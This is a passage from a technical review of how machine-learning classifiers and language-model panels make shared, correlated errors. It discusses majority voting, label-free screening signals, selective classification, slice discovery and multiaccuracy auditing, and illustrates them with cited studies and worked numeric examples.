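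The critics' more useful objection was to how Knight and Leveson scored votes. A vote counted as failed whenever most of the programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson defended this by arguing that a system which returns no answer has still failed. But someone who can send a case to a person should count differing wrong outputs separately from matching ones, because disagreement can trigger deferral, while agreement on a wrong answer goes unnoticed.

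### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A common way to summarise shared errors is to measure how strongly the errors of each pair of voters correlate and take the average. This figure cannot show how often all the voters fail together, or even how often the majority does. Suppose two panels of three voters each answer 100 questions:

| Number of questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter is wrong | 20 | 20 |
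| Each pair is wrong together | 5 | 5 |
| All three are wrong | 0 | 5 |
| The majority is wrong | 15 | 5 |

In Panel A, each pair of voters shares five errors that the third voter avoids. In Panel B, all three voters are wrong on the same five questions, and no two of them share any other error. The correlation between any two voters is 0.06 in both panels, yet a majority vote is right 85% of the time in Panel A and 95% in Panel B.

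The all-wrong rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the panel's answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to the model that seems best suited to it. Such a method must be wrong when every answer is wrong. Its maximum accuracy is 100% for Panel A and 95% for Panel B, though Panel B's vote is more accurate. A low all-wrong rate therefore means that a perfect selector would be accurate, but a vote may still do poorly.

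In the running example, all five voters are wrong together on 1.6% of cases, but the majority is wrong on 4.8%. With more voters, the share of cases where all of them are wrong falls towards zero, but the majority vote's error rate does not.

### The all-wrong rate of 67 models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate for 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 open-ended questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all the models were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. Chen compared this with a statistical model that matches each language model's error rate and the correlation between each pair's errors as closely as possible, and adds no other dependence. It predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.3%.

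The underestimate grows with the size of the panel. A simpler version of the prediction is accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen attributes this to a small share of questions that every model gets wrong. In a larger panel, the models rarely all fail by chance, but they still all fail on these questions, and an average over pairs of models gives such questions too little weight.

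The all-wrong rate is a proportion, so the Clopper–Pearson interval gives its margin of error. For 17 questions out of 330, the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. The lower end implies that no method of choosing among these models' answers is likely to exceed 97.0% accuracy on questions of this kind. The best single model scored 83.6%, so combining models could add at most about 13.4 points. This check needs labels but only one answer from each model per question. The panel is not worth building if the largest possible gain is too small to justify its cost.

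The 5.2% probably overstates what the models could not solve. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) ran one model, Qwen3-235B, twelve times on each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and it got the right answer at least once on 98.6% of them. It failed to solve at most seven problems, so it could solve at least ten of Chen's seventeen. Chen matched final answers against a key, while Liu's grader tested for mathematical equivalence. If correct answers are rejected because their form differs from the key, all 67 models can appear to fail together. Chen found a similar excess on programming problems, which are graded by running the code, but that excess comes from only five problems that all 18 models failed.

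The format of the questions also affects how often all the models are wrong together. On 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, Chen found none that every model missed when the models chose from a list of options. When they answered the same questions without the options, every model missed the same ten. A large panel answering multiple-choice questions will usually include a model that guesses right.

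### Panels that gained little

Lucky guesses also affect a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 independent random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The result is therefore almost no evidence that the models collectively know the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way.

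The vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, almost ten points above their average of about 75% but below the four best models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. One depended on a document that the models had not received and another was ambiguous, so even when every model misses a question, the cause is not always a model error.

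Language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two multiple-choice leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

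Newer models behave similarly when they act as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast language models of autumn 2026 with Jev, a classifier that grades text against a list of criteria. It counted departures from human ratings as errors. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters, so part of the overlap may reflect a shared scoring convention. Sending Jev's least certain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

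Polling has also failed to improve factual answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters yes/no and true/false questions. Taking the majority of 25 answers from one model gave no consistent gain over a single answer. On one set of factual questions, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left Qwen3-235B's at 69.9%. Pooling 125 answers from all five models was no more reliable, and weighting votes by the models' stated confidence did not help. The benchmarks had only 35 to 100 questions each, so the study could have missed gains of several points.

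The smallest set was 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark meant to be hard for AI models. The five models' single answers were right between 10% and 28% of the time, far below the chance level of 50%. Majority voting changed these scores by about three points at most. Most errors in the single answers were evidently systematic, so voting could do little to amplify or correct them.

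### Panels that improved the result

Ning Liu got much better results with a panel of four different models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved a problem once without seeing the others' work. Liu then took twelve solutions by Qwen3-235B and selected the one whose final answer matched that of most of the panel. Liu's comparison included a majority vote over the same twelve solutions and four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions.

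| Percentage of right answers | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of one model's twelve solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Best trained verifier | 95.6 | 56.7 | 32.3 |
| Four-model panel | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Perfect selection from the twelve | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

The panel matched or beat every verifier without any training of its own. Its leads over the best verifier on MATH-500 and GPQA could be due to chance, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. On GPQA, the panel still selected a wrong answer almost two thirds of the time.

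Liu attributes the gain to models making different mistakes. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Some of the gain may instead come from knowledge that the other three models contain and Qwen3-235B lacks. When accuracy was held equal, panels of different models beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

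Liu also counted the cases in which all four models gave the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, which made up 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

Groups can improve numerical estimates in a different way, because guesses that are too high can cancel guesses that are too low. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks, using a total of 960 prompts. Combining estimates, whether from one model or several, lowered the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points.

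Fortuna and Bertalanič found a far smaller benefit on 529 questions from the collection that supplied five of those eight tasks. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and never by more than 5.4%. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Percentage error has no upper limit when a guess is too high, so removing a few extreme overestimates can greatly lower the average. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured error in orders of magnitude and capped the largest errors. Their models were also small, mostly under 15 billion parameters, with a range of 3 to 72 billion. Brenne and Meske used leading commercial models from 2025, but tested them on only eight tasks.

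### What separates the two sets of results

Much of the conflict arises because studies compare the vote with different baselines. A vote often beats the average member of a panel, as it did on Colombian law, but it seldom beats the best member unless the members are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, the vote scored on average ten points below the panel's best member. Among models of similar accuracy, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similar models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture significantly beat a team of the most accurate model.

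If a labelled sample shows that one model is clearly better than the others, using that model alone is usually better than using a panel. Ning Liu accepts that a panel does not beat its best member when the members' strengths are very unequal, but argues that panels are still useful because people rarely know in advance which member is best. This is a good reason to use a panel when there are no labels, but a much weaker one when there are a few hundred labels.

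Voting also works better on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions, because wrong votes can split among several answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on which a model's most common answer was wrong. Depending on the model, the leading wrong answer took between 20% and 63% of the wrong votes. At the low end, the right answer could win the vote with a modest rise in frequency. On problems from the MATH benchmark the range was 65% to 87%, so wrong votes can still concentrate on one answer.

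None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so newer panels may benefit less from voting, but this extrapolates from models at least a year and a half old. Measuring one's own panel takes fairly few labelled questions. Liu used the members' accuracy, the correlation of their errors and the spread of their wrong answers to predict a panel's accuracy to within about five points with 198 labelled questions, and to within about one and a half points with 500.

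## Screening for failure regions without human labels

Human labels are expensive. Screening with only unlabelled inputs and the classifier's outputs, such as its answers and confidence, can pick out cases that deserve a closer look. It cannot establish that the classifier does worse than chance in a region, because the same inputs and outputs could come from a good classifier or a bad one.

### What unlabelled data leaves open

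If the true answer to each of the 500 cases in the running example's failure region were reversed, the classifier's error rate there would be 20% instead of 80%, and its overall error rate would be 5.75% instead of 8.75%. The inputs and the classifier's answers and confidence would stay the same, so any calculation that uses only these would give the same result, even though the region would no longer be a failure region.

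Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a classifier's accuracy on a new set of inputs without labels requires an assumption that fixes how likely each label is for each new input. This is true even if we know everything about the old inputs and their labels, and how often each new input occurs. No single method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore works for every kind of change between the old and new data.

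Screening without human labels still requires an assumption when several classifiers are available. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates each classifier's accuracy from the classifiers' answers alone, for questions with two possible answers. Its guarantee assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent given the true answer. If the classifiers share a failure region, this assumption is violated, and their matching wrong answers look like evidence of accuracy.

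### Confidence

Screening by confidence assumes that a classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Its confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers or, if it is a language model, by prompting it to rate its confidence.

Garg and colleagues use confidence to estimate overall accuracy. On labelled data, they choose a threshold so that the share of inputs with confidence below it equals the error rate. They then estimate the error rate on new inputs as the share that falls below the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, their estimates' average error was a quarter to a half that of earlier methods. But a good estimate of the total need not show where the errors are. In the running example, 875 cases would fall below the threshold, and the estimate for similar data would be right even if all 875 lay outside the failure region.

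Confidence works best on errors that change from one sample to the next. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated these from self-consistent errors, where a model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A useless signal scores 0.5. The results for Llama 3.1-8B on a set of science questions were typical:

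| Signal | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states added | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The last two signals need labelled examples for training, which in this test came from a different dataset. They still lost accuracy on self-consistent errors. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones.

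### Agreement among samples

Checking whether repeated samples agree assumes that a model's right answers are more stable than its wrong ones. But with two possible answers, agreement depends only on how far the local error rate is from one half. An input with 80% local error produces the same mix of close and lopsided votes as one with 20%.

Agreement can still help somewhat. If the classifier labels every case in the running example five times, its answers will split on about 336 of the 500 cases in the region and 2,149 of the 9,500 outside it. The region therefore makes up 13.5% of the split cases, compared with 5% of all cases. This difference arises because the classifier is more consistent outside the region than inside it. If its local error rate in the region were 95%, answers would split equally often in both groups, and agreement would not help find the region.

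Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, altered finance questions in up to ten ways each, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options, and scored how consistent each model's answers were for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. About 90% of the 23,170 results reached a consistency of 0.8, a common cut-off, and these contained 60% of the errors. In 77.7% of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

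The 60% figure understates how useful consistency was. Based on the counts, the error rate was 5.8% among the consistent results and 33.7% among the rest. Reviewing the least consistent tenth would find 40% of the errors. Raising the cut-off would find few more, because most of the remaining errors had nearly perfect consistency.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a better sign of correctness for some models than for others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases, only slightly lower than the 52% error rate across all cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, the error rate was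 42% overall and 28% at high agreement.

When repeated runs of a model agree on a wrong answer, the agreement can mostly be explained by a stable preference for that answer on that question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these preferences from some runs and simulated independent votes for the others. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in five open models and 59% to 93% of it in GPT-4.1. This supports the earlier model of independent calls with a fixed local error rate, though the GPT-4.1 data came from a less controlled procedure.

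### The GPQA Diamond voting study

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked whether easily computed signals could identify the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. The study drew 64 samples from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, for each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. It then compared the accuracy of the most common answer with that of a single sample.

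| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The average can rise while most questions get worse because the gains can be larger than the losses. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose only 20 points, while one where the right answer is the most common, at 40%, can gain 60. Bahuguna predicted that voting would harm at least a third of questions, and confirmed this on 151 questions set aside to test it.

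If the correct answers were known, choosing the best number of votes for each question would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. The corrected estimate is a gain of 10 to 14 points over a single sample. Bahuguna then tried to get some of this gain without labels.

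The first attempt was a gate based on agreement. It drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about 0.1 points below using the 64-sample vote on every input, but the gate used roughly a third fewer samples. This is a weak test of agreement as a signal, because the gate had little chance of improving on the vote. When eight samples agree on a wrong answer, a vote of 64 usually returns the same answer.

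A better test is to compare how often the most common answer was right at different levels of agreement. For Qwen, it was right on 52.5% of questions with at least 75% agreement and on about 30% of the others. For Llama, it was right on 28.6% of the high-agreement questions and 32% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. High agreement was therefore a sign of accuracy for Qwen but apparently not for Llama. Bahuguna doesn't identify the reason, but GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, which probably leads models to choose them consistently.

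The second gate used token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each successive piece of text. If the average entropy over four samples was low, the gate returned their most common answer. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64 samples. On the 151 questions, the gate beat always taking a vote of 64 by less than 0.1 points for either model. The average covered about 600 tokens of reasoning, only one of which was the answer, so it measured how predictable the prose was and contained almost no information about how certain the model was of its answer.

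Bahuguna next measured certainty at the answer token, using new samples from Qwen. The answer-token margin is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter. Across all questions, 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10. The difference is small, but its 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.9 points excludes zero. Among samples for the same question, right ones had a margin above 10 less often than wrong ones, by 1.4 points, but the interval included zero.

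The margin fails within a question because, in nearly every sample, the model is extremely certain by the time it reaches the answer. Samples that contradicted the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the letter given. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already determined the answer.

The margin helps a little when comparing different questions to decide which to send to a person, but not when choosing among conflicting answers to the same question. The margin result comes from one small model, and both models are much weaker than those of late 2026. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models but could not within the available budget.

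### Disagreement between models

When two models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same application, therefore treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking and agreement as weak evidence of correctness. The system's developers found their first unnoticed wrong translation when a second model, which they were trying in order to save money, disagreed with the first.

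A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one model's answer to another and computed the probability the second assigned to each token. Their score is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. For a one-token answer, the score is one divided by the token's probability, so a 50% probability scores 2 and a 1% probability scores 100.

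On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Results varied by pair and task. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the AUROC reached 0.90, but when it checked Llama-3-8B on trivia questions with supporting text, Llama's own uncertainty was the better signal. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Comparing models works only if the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1-70B. The overlap was much greater for the stronger models in the finance study, where Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each wrong on roughly 10% of their shared items, and that about two thirds of these errors were on the same items. The measures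 differ, since two models can both be wrong on an item but give different answers, but a second model may well catch fewer errors as models improve.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train a group of models to disagree with the classifier where it is wrong. They flag inputs on which most of the group disagrees with the classifier, assign those inputs different labels, and retrain the group to find more. Their guarantee requires the group to be right wherever the classifier is right, and either right or divided on errors it has not yet found. If a misleading feature caused the failure region, models trained on the same data often learn the same rule and agree on the wrong answer, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

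### Contradictions between related answers

A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" has made an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) extend this check to two models, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim.

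The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. For example, suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. Their shared error rate is 10%, and the 6 contradictions show that it is at least 6%. The bound requires every pair to contain exactly one true claim, but it does not require the models to err independently.

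In the other four pairs of this example, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. If both models do this, their answers are consistent and look exactly as they would if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the frequency of such shared errors cannot be determined from unlabelled answers, because label reversal also applies to one pair at a time. Swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared right answer into a shared wrong one without changing any observation.

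In tests of 15 open models on four sets of paired claims, contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes to everything, and adjusting for it lowered the range to 30% to 78%. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations contradicted themselves less. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed only 5% to 39% of their shared errors.

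This check therefore provides less evidence of errors in more consistent models. It will miss a misleading rule that a model applies consistently, and such rules are a likely cause of failure regions.

### Hand-written rules

People who know an application can often describe what plausible outputs look like. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) describes short programs that use such knowledge to flag suspicious outputs. One flags video detections in which a car briefly disappears and then returns. Another flags cases where a heart-rhythm classifier changes its diagnosis and changes back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for the condition it detects.

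Kang and colleagues checked 50 outputs flagged by each of six rules and found that 88% to 100% were model errors. Some errors in the traffic video had confidence at about the 94th percentile, so a search for low confidence would have missed them. However, they did not measure what share of all errors the rules caught. A rule can catch an error only if the person who wrote it anticipated that kind of error and the error breaks a visible pattern. For example, a rule that flags flickering detections does not fire if the model misses a car in every frame.

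### Distance from the training data

Distance signals measure how unlike the training data an input is, on the assumption that a classifier does worse on unfamiliar inputs. They can catch inputs like the structurally remote molecules described earlier, on which a model's ranking was worse than chance. They miss failure regions made of ordinary-looking inputs. The sentence pairs that misled BERT used simple words and grammar, so there is no reason to expect a distance measure to flag them.

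Distance is also unreliable as a general signal. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models accepted and ranked them by how unusual the models' internal activations were. The AUROC was almost 0.9 on simple factual statements but about 0.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions.

If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, one can estimate accuracy on the new inputs by reweighting labelled data from the old inputs to match the new mix. Garg and colleagues point out that this also requires the new inputs to be of kinds that occur in the old data. The method therefore fails on inputs unlike anything in the labelled set, which are the inputs a distance signal flags.

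### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Selective classification accepts only answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and defers the rest to a person. This usually raises accuracy on the accepted cases, but can lower it inside a failure region.

Suppose the classifier in the running example tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones outside the region, and a confidence threshold rejects 25% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones there. Inside the region, a misleading feature makes the classifier confident in wrong answers, so the same threshold rejects 60% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

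| | Accept everything | Apply the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases inside the region | 500 | 340 |
| Accuracy inside the region | 20% | 11.8% |
| Accepted cases outside the region | 9,500 | 6,959 |
| Accuracy outside the region | 95% | 97.3% |
| Overall accuracy on accepted cases | 91.25% | 93.3% |
| Share of accepted errors from the region | 46% | 61% |

Only 160 of the 2,701 deferred cases (5.9%) come from the region, barely more than the 5% that deferring cases at random would give. The threshold still appears to work because overall accuracy improves.

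Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this effect in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested five datasets with known misleading features and measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst. On CelebA, where the model classified celebrity photographs by hair colour, this accuracy started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. On three other datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, a language inference task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

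They also prove when raising the confidence threshold lowers accuracy instead of increasing it. A right answer's margin is its confidence, and a wrong answer's margin is its confidence with a minus sign. If the margins follow a symmetric distribution such as the bell curve, accuracy rises with the threshold when it starts above one half and falls when it starts below. In a group that starts below one half, the centre of the curve is below zero, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Real margins are often lopsided, and on two of the datasets accuracy on the worst group started above one half but eventually fell.

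Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on their worst group, stricter thresholds improved accuracy on every group. This training required knowing the groups, so it does not help with a region nobody has found yet.

### Ranking cases for human labels

These signals are useful for deciding which cases people should check first, even when they are too weak to decide whether an answer is right. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two models accepted by how close either model's internal score was to its decision boundary. Of the 10% ranked closest, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. The ranking needed no labels beyond those used to train the classifiers that produced the scores. Detectors trained on labelled shared errors from other datasets did worse, so such labels are not a dependable substitute.

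Each signal misses different errors, so it makes sense to take candidates from several. Disagreement with a second model can expose an error that the first model repeats every time, and a hand-written rule can expose one that both models share. Some labels should also go to randomly chosen cases that no signal flags. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field, to measure how many errors it misses. In the running example with five calls per case, a reviewer who checked only split votes would never see the region's 164 cases on which all five calls gave the same wrong answer.

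## Finding failure regions in data that already has labels

Once people have labelled a set of cases, a program can search for what the classifier's mistakes have in common, which researchers call slice discovery. The program takes the inputs, their labels and the classifier's predictions, and returns groups of cases with high error, ideally with a description of each. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the output as a set of slicing functions, which are rules for deciding whether a case belongs to a group.

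The labelled cases should be ones the classifier did not train on. Deep learning models fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there reveal little about new cases (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*). If the classifier is a language model following a prompt, any cases used to write or tune the prompt count as training data too.

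It also helps to set some labels aside until the search is over. A search selects groups with high error rates, and some of those rates are high only by luck. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore fit each method on one labelled set and score its groups on another. In the running example, splitting 1,000 labelled cases into two halves puts about 25 cases from the failure region in each. In each half, the classifier will be wrong on about 20 of those 25 cases and on about 24 of the other 475.

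### Searching recorded features

The simplest method uses features already recorded for each case, such as a document's date, language or length. The program groups the cases by the values of each feature, then by pairs and triples of values, and lists the groups with the highest error. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that most early work on slice discovery took this approach. Its great advantage is that every group comes with a description, such as "contracts in French from before 2010", which applies equally well to unlabeled cases.

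The number of groups grows quickly as conditions are combined. Twenty yes/no features give 40 single conditions, 760 pairs and 9,120 triples, or 9,920 groups in all. If the classifier's errors fell at random on 8.75% of cases and each group held five labelled cases, about 58 groups would have accuracy below one half, compared with fewer than one if each held ten. A minimum group size therefore removes most of the groups that do badly only by chance, and statistical tests for false discoveries can screen the rest.

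A bigger problem is that the relevant feature may not exist. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on a website for sharing model evaluations. Almost all the features developers used to group their data were existing annotations or values a short program could compute, such as text length. Many useful features are harder to compute. When Yang and colleagues looked for hotel reviews about location, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of them, and a longer list of keywords found 65%.

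A feature that roughly matches a failure region can also hide it. In the running example, a feature might cover all 500 cases in the region and 400 ordinary ones. The classifier gets 400 of the region's cases and 20 of the ordinary ones wrong, so its error rate on the whole group is 420 / 900, or 47%, which is not worse than chance.

AI models can now generate features automatically, but they produce a lot of candidates. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested HiBug2, which tags objects in photographs and then searches for combinations of tags with high error. It returned 3,666 groups, which someone would still have to read through to find the useful ones. Under a loose criterion, 36% of the groups were related to a type of error that experts had identified in the same data, and together they covered 71% of the experts' types.

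### Clustering embeddings

Images and free text often come with no recorded features at all. Most methods for such data start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, in which similar inputs get similar numbers. They then look for clusters of nearby inputs with many errors. Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space, computes an embedding for each input.
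2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the cases into groups using their embeddings, correct answers and predictions.
3. **Describe.** The program chooses a phrase for each group by comparing the group's embedding with those of thousands of candidate phrases.

The statistical model in the second step assumes that each case comes from one of several hidden groups. Within a group, the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution, and each correct answer and each prediction has its own frequency. If z is a case's embedding, y its correct answer and ŷ the classifier's prediction, the model chooses the groups to maximise

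Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where i runs over cases and j over groups. The parameter γ controls how much the answers matter. If γ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by content. A larger γ favours groups that share one kind of mistake. For the classifier that learned to tell dogs from cats by colour, content alone might put white dogs with other dogs or with white cats. Including the answers pulls together the white dogs that the classifier calls cats.

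To describe a group, Domino averages its members' embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for the white dogs would probably be "dog", which doesn't explain why the classifier fails on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, the model did badly on a known group, because they had either trained it on data arranged to cause the weakness or simulated a model that had it. They scored the methods by precision-at-10. A method ranks the members of each group it finds by how strongly they belong, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the known group. If the known group is white dogs and eight of the top ten are white dogs,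 precision-at-10 is 0.8.

Precision-at-10 is usually computed for whichever of the method's groups best matches the known group, so a method that returns more groups has more chances to score well. If the known group makes up 5% of the inputs, ten random cases would score 0.05 on average, but the best of 20 random sets of ten would score about 0.2. Precision-at-10 also ignores everything below the top ten, so a group of several hundred cases can score perfectly even if most of them are outside the known group.

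Domino identified 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The phrase it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the photograph settings, depending on the cause of the errors.

Domino did less well where the errors came from a misleading feature, the most likely cause of failure regions. In photographs, a very simple baseline beat its statistical model on these groups. The baseline groups cases by their correct answer and the classifier's prediction, so one group might be all the dogs that the classifier called cats. This works because most mistakes of one type may have the same cause. But nobody can assign a new case to one of these groups without knowing its correct answer. The baseline gives people a useful set of mistakes to read, but they still have to work out a description of the failure region.

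### Training an auditor on the errors

Another approach is to train a second model, the auditor, to predict which inputs the classifier gets wrong. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) uses the auditor both to find these inputs and to correct the classifier's answers on them.

The classifier gives each input x a probability f(x) that the answer is yes. The residual is f(x) − y, where y is 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no. The auditor uses labelled cases to learn a function h(x), with values between −1 and 1, that follows the residual as closely as possible. The classifier passes the audit if the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y) is no more than a chosen tolerance α.

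Suppose the classifier in the running example is always 90% confident and predicts yes for half the cases in the failure region. Where it predicts yes, the right answer is yes only 20% of the time, so the average residual is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Where it predicts no, the average residual is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. These cancel out over the whole region, so an auditor that checked only the region's average would miss the problem. Kim and colleagues avoid this by also running separate audits on the inputs predicted yes and those predicted no.

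The tolerance limits how small a region the audit can catch. The yes half of the region contains 2.5% of all cases, so a function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere has an average product of 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175. This is below a tolerance of 0.02, so these errors alone would not make the classifier fail the audit. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of labels the guarantee requires per round of auditing.

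If the classifier fails the audit, the correction multiplies f(x) by e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the step size, and rescales the result to a probability. This lowers the probability of yes where the auditor found it too high and raises it where it was too low. The procedure then repeats the audit with fresh labelled data until the classifier passes. An answer flips when its probability crosses one half. If the correction flipped every answer in the failure region and changed nothing else, the 400 errors there would fall to 100.

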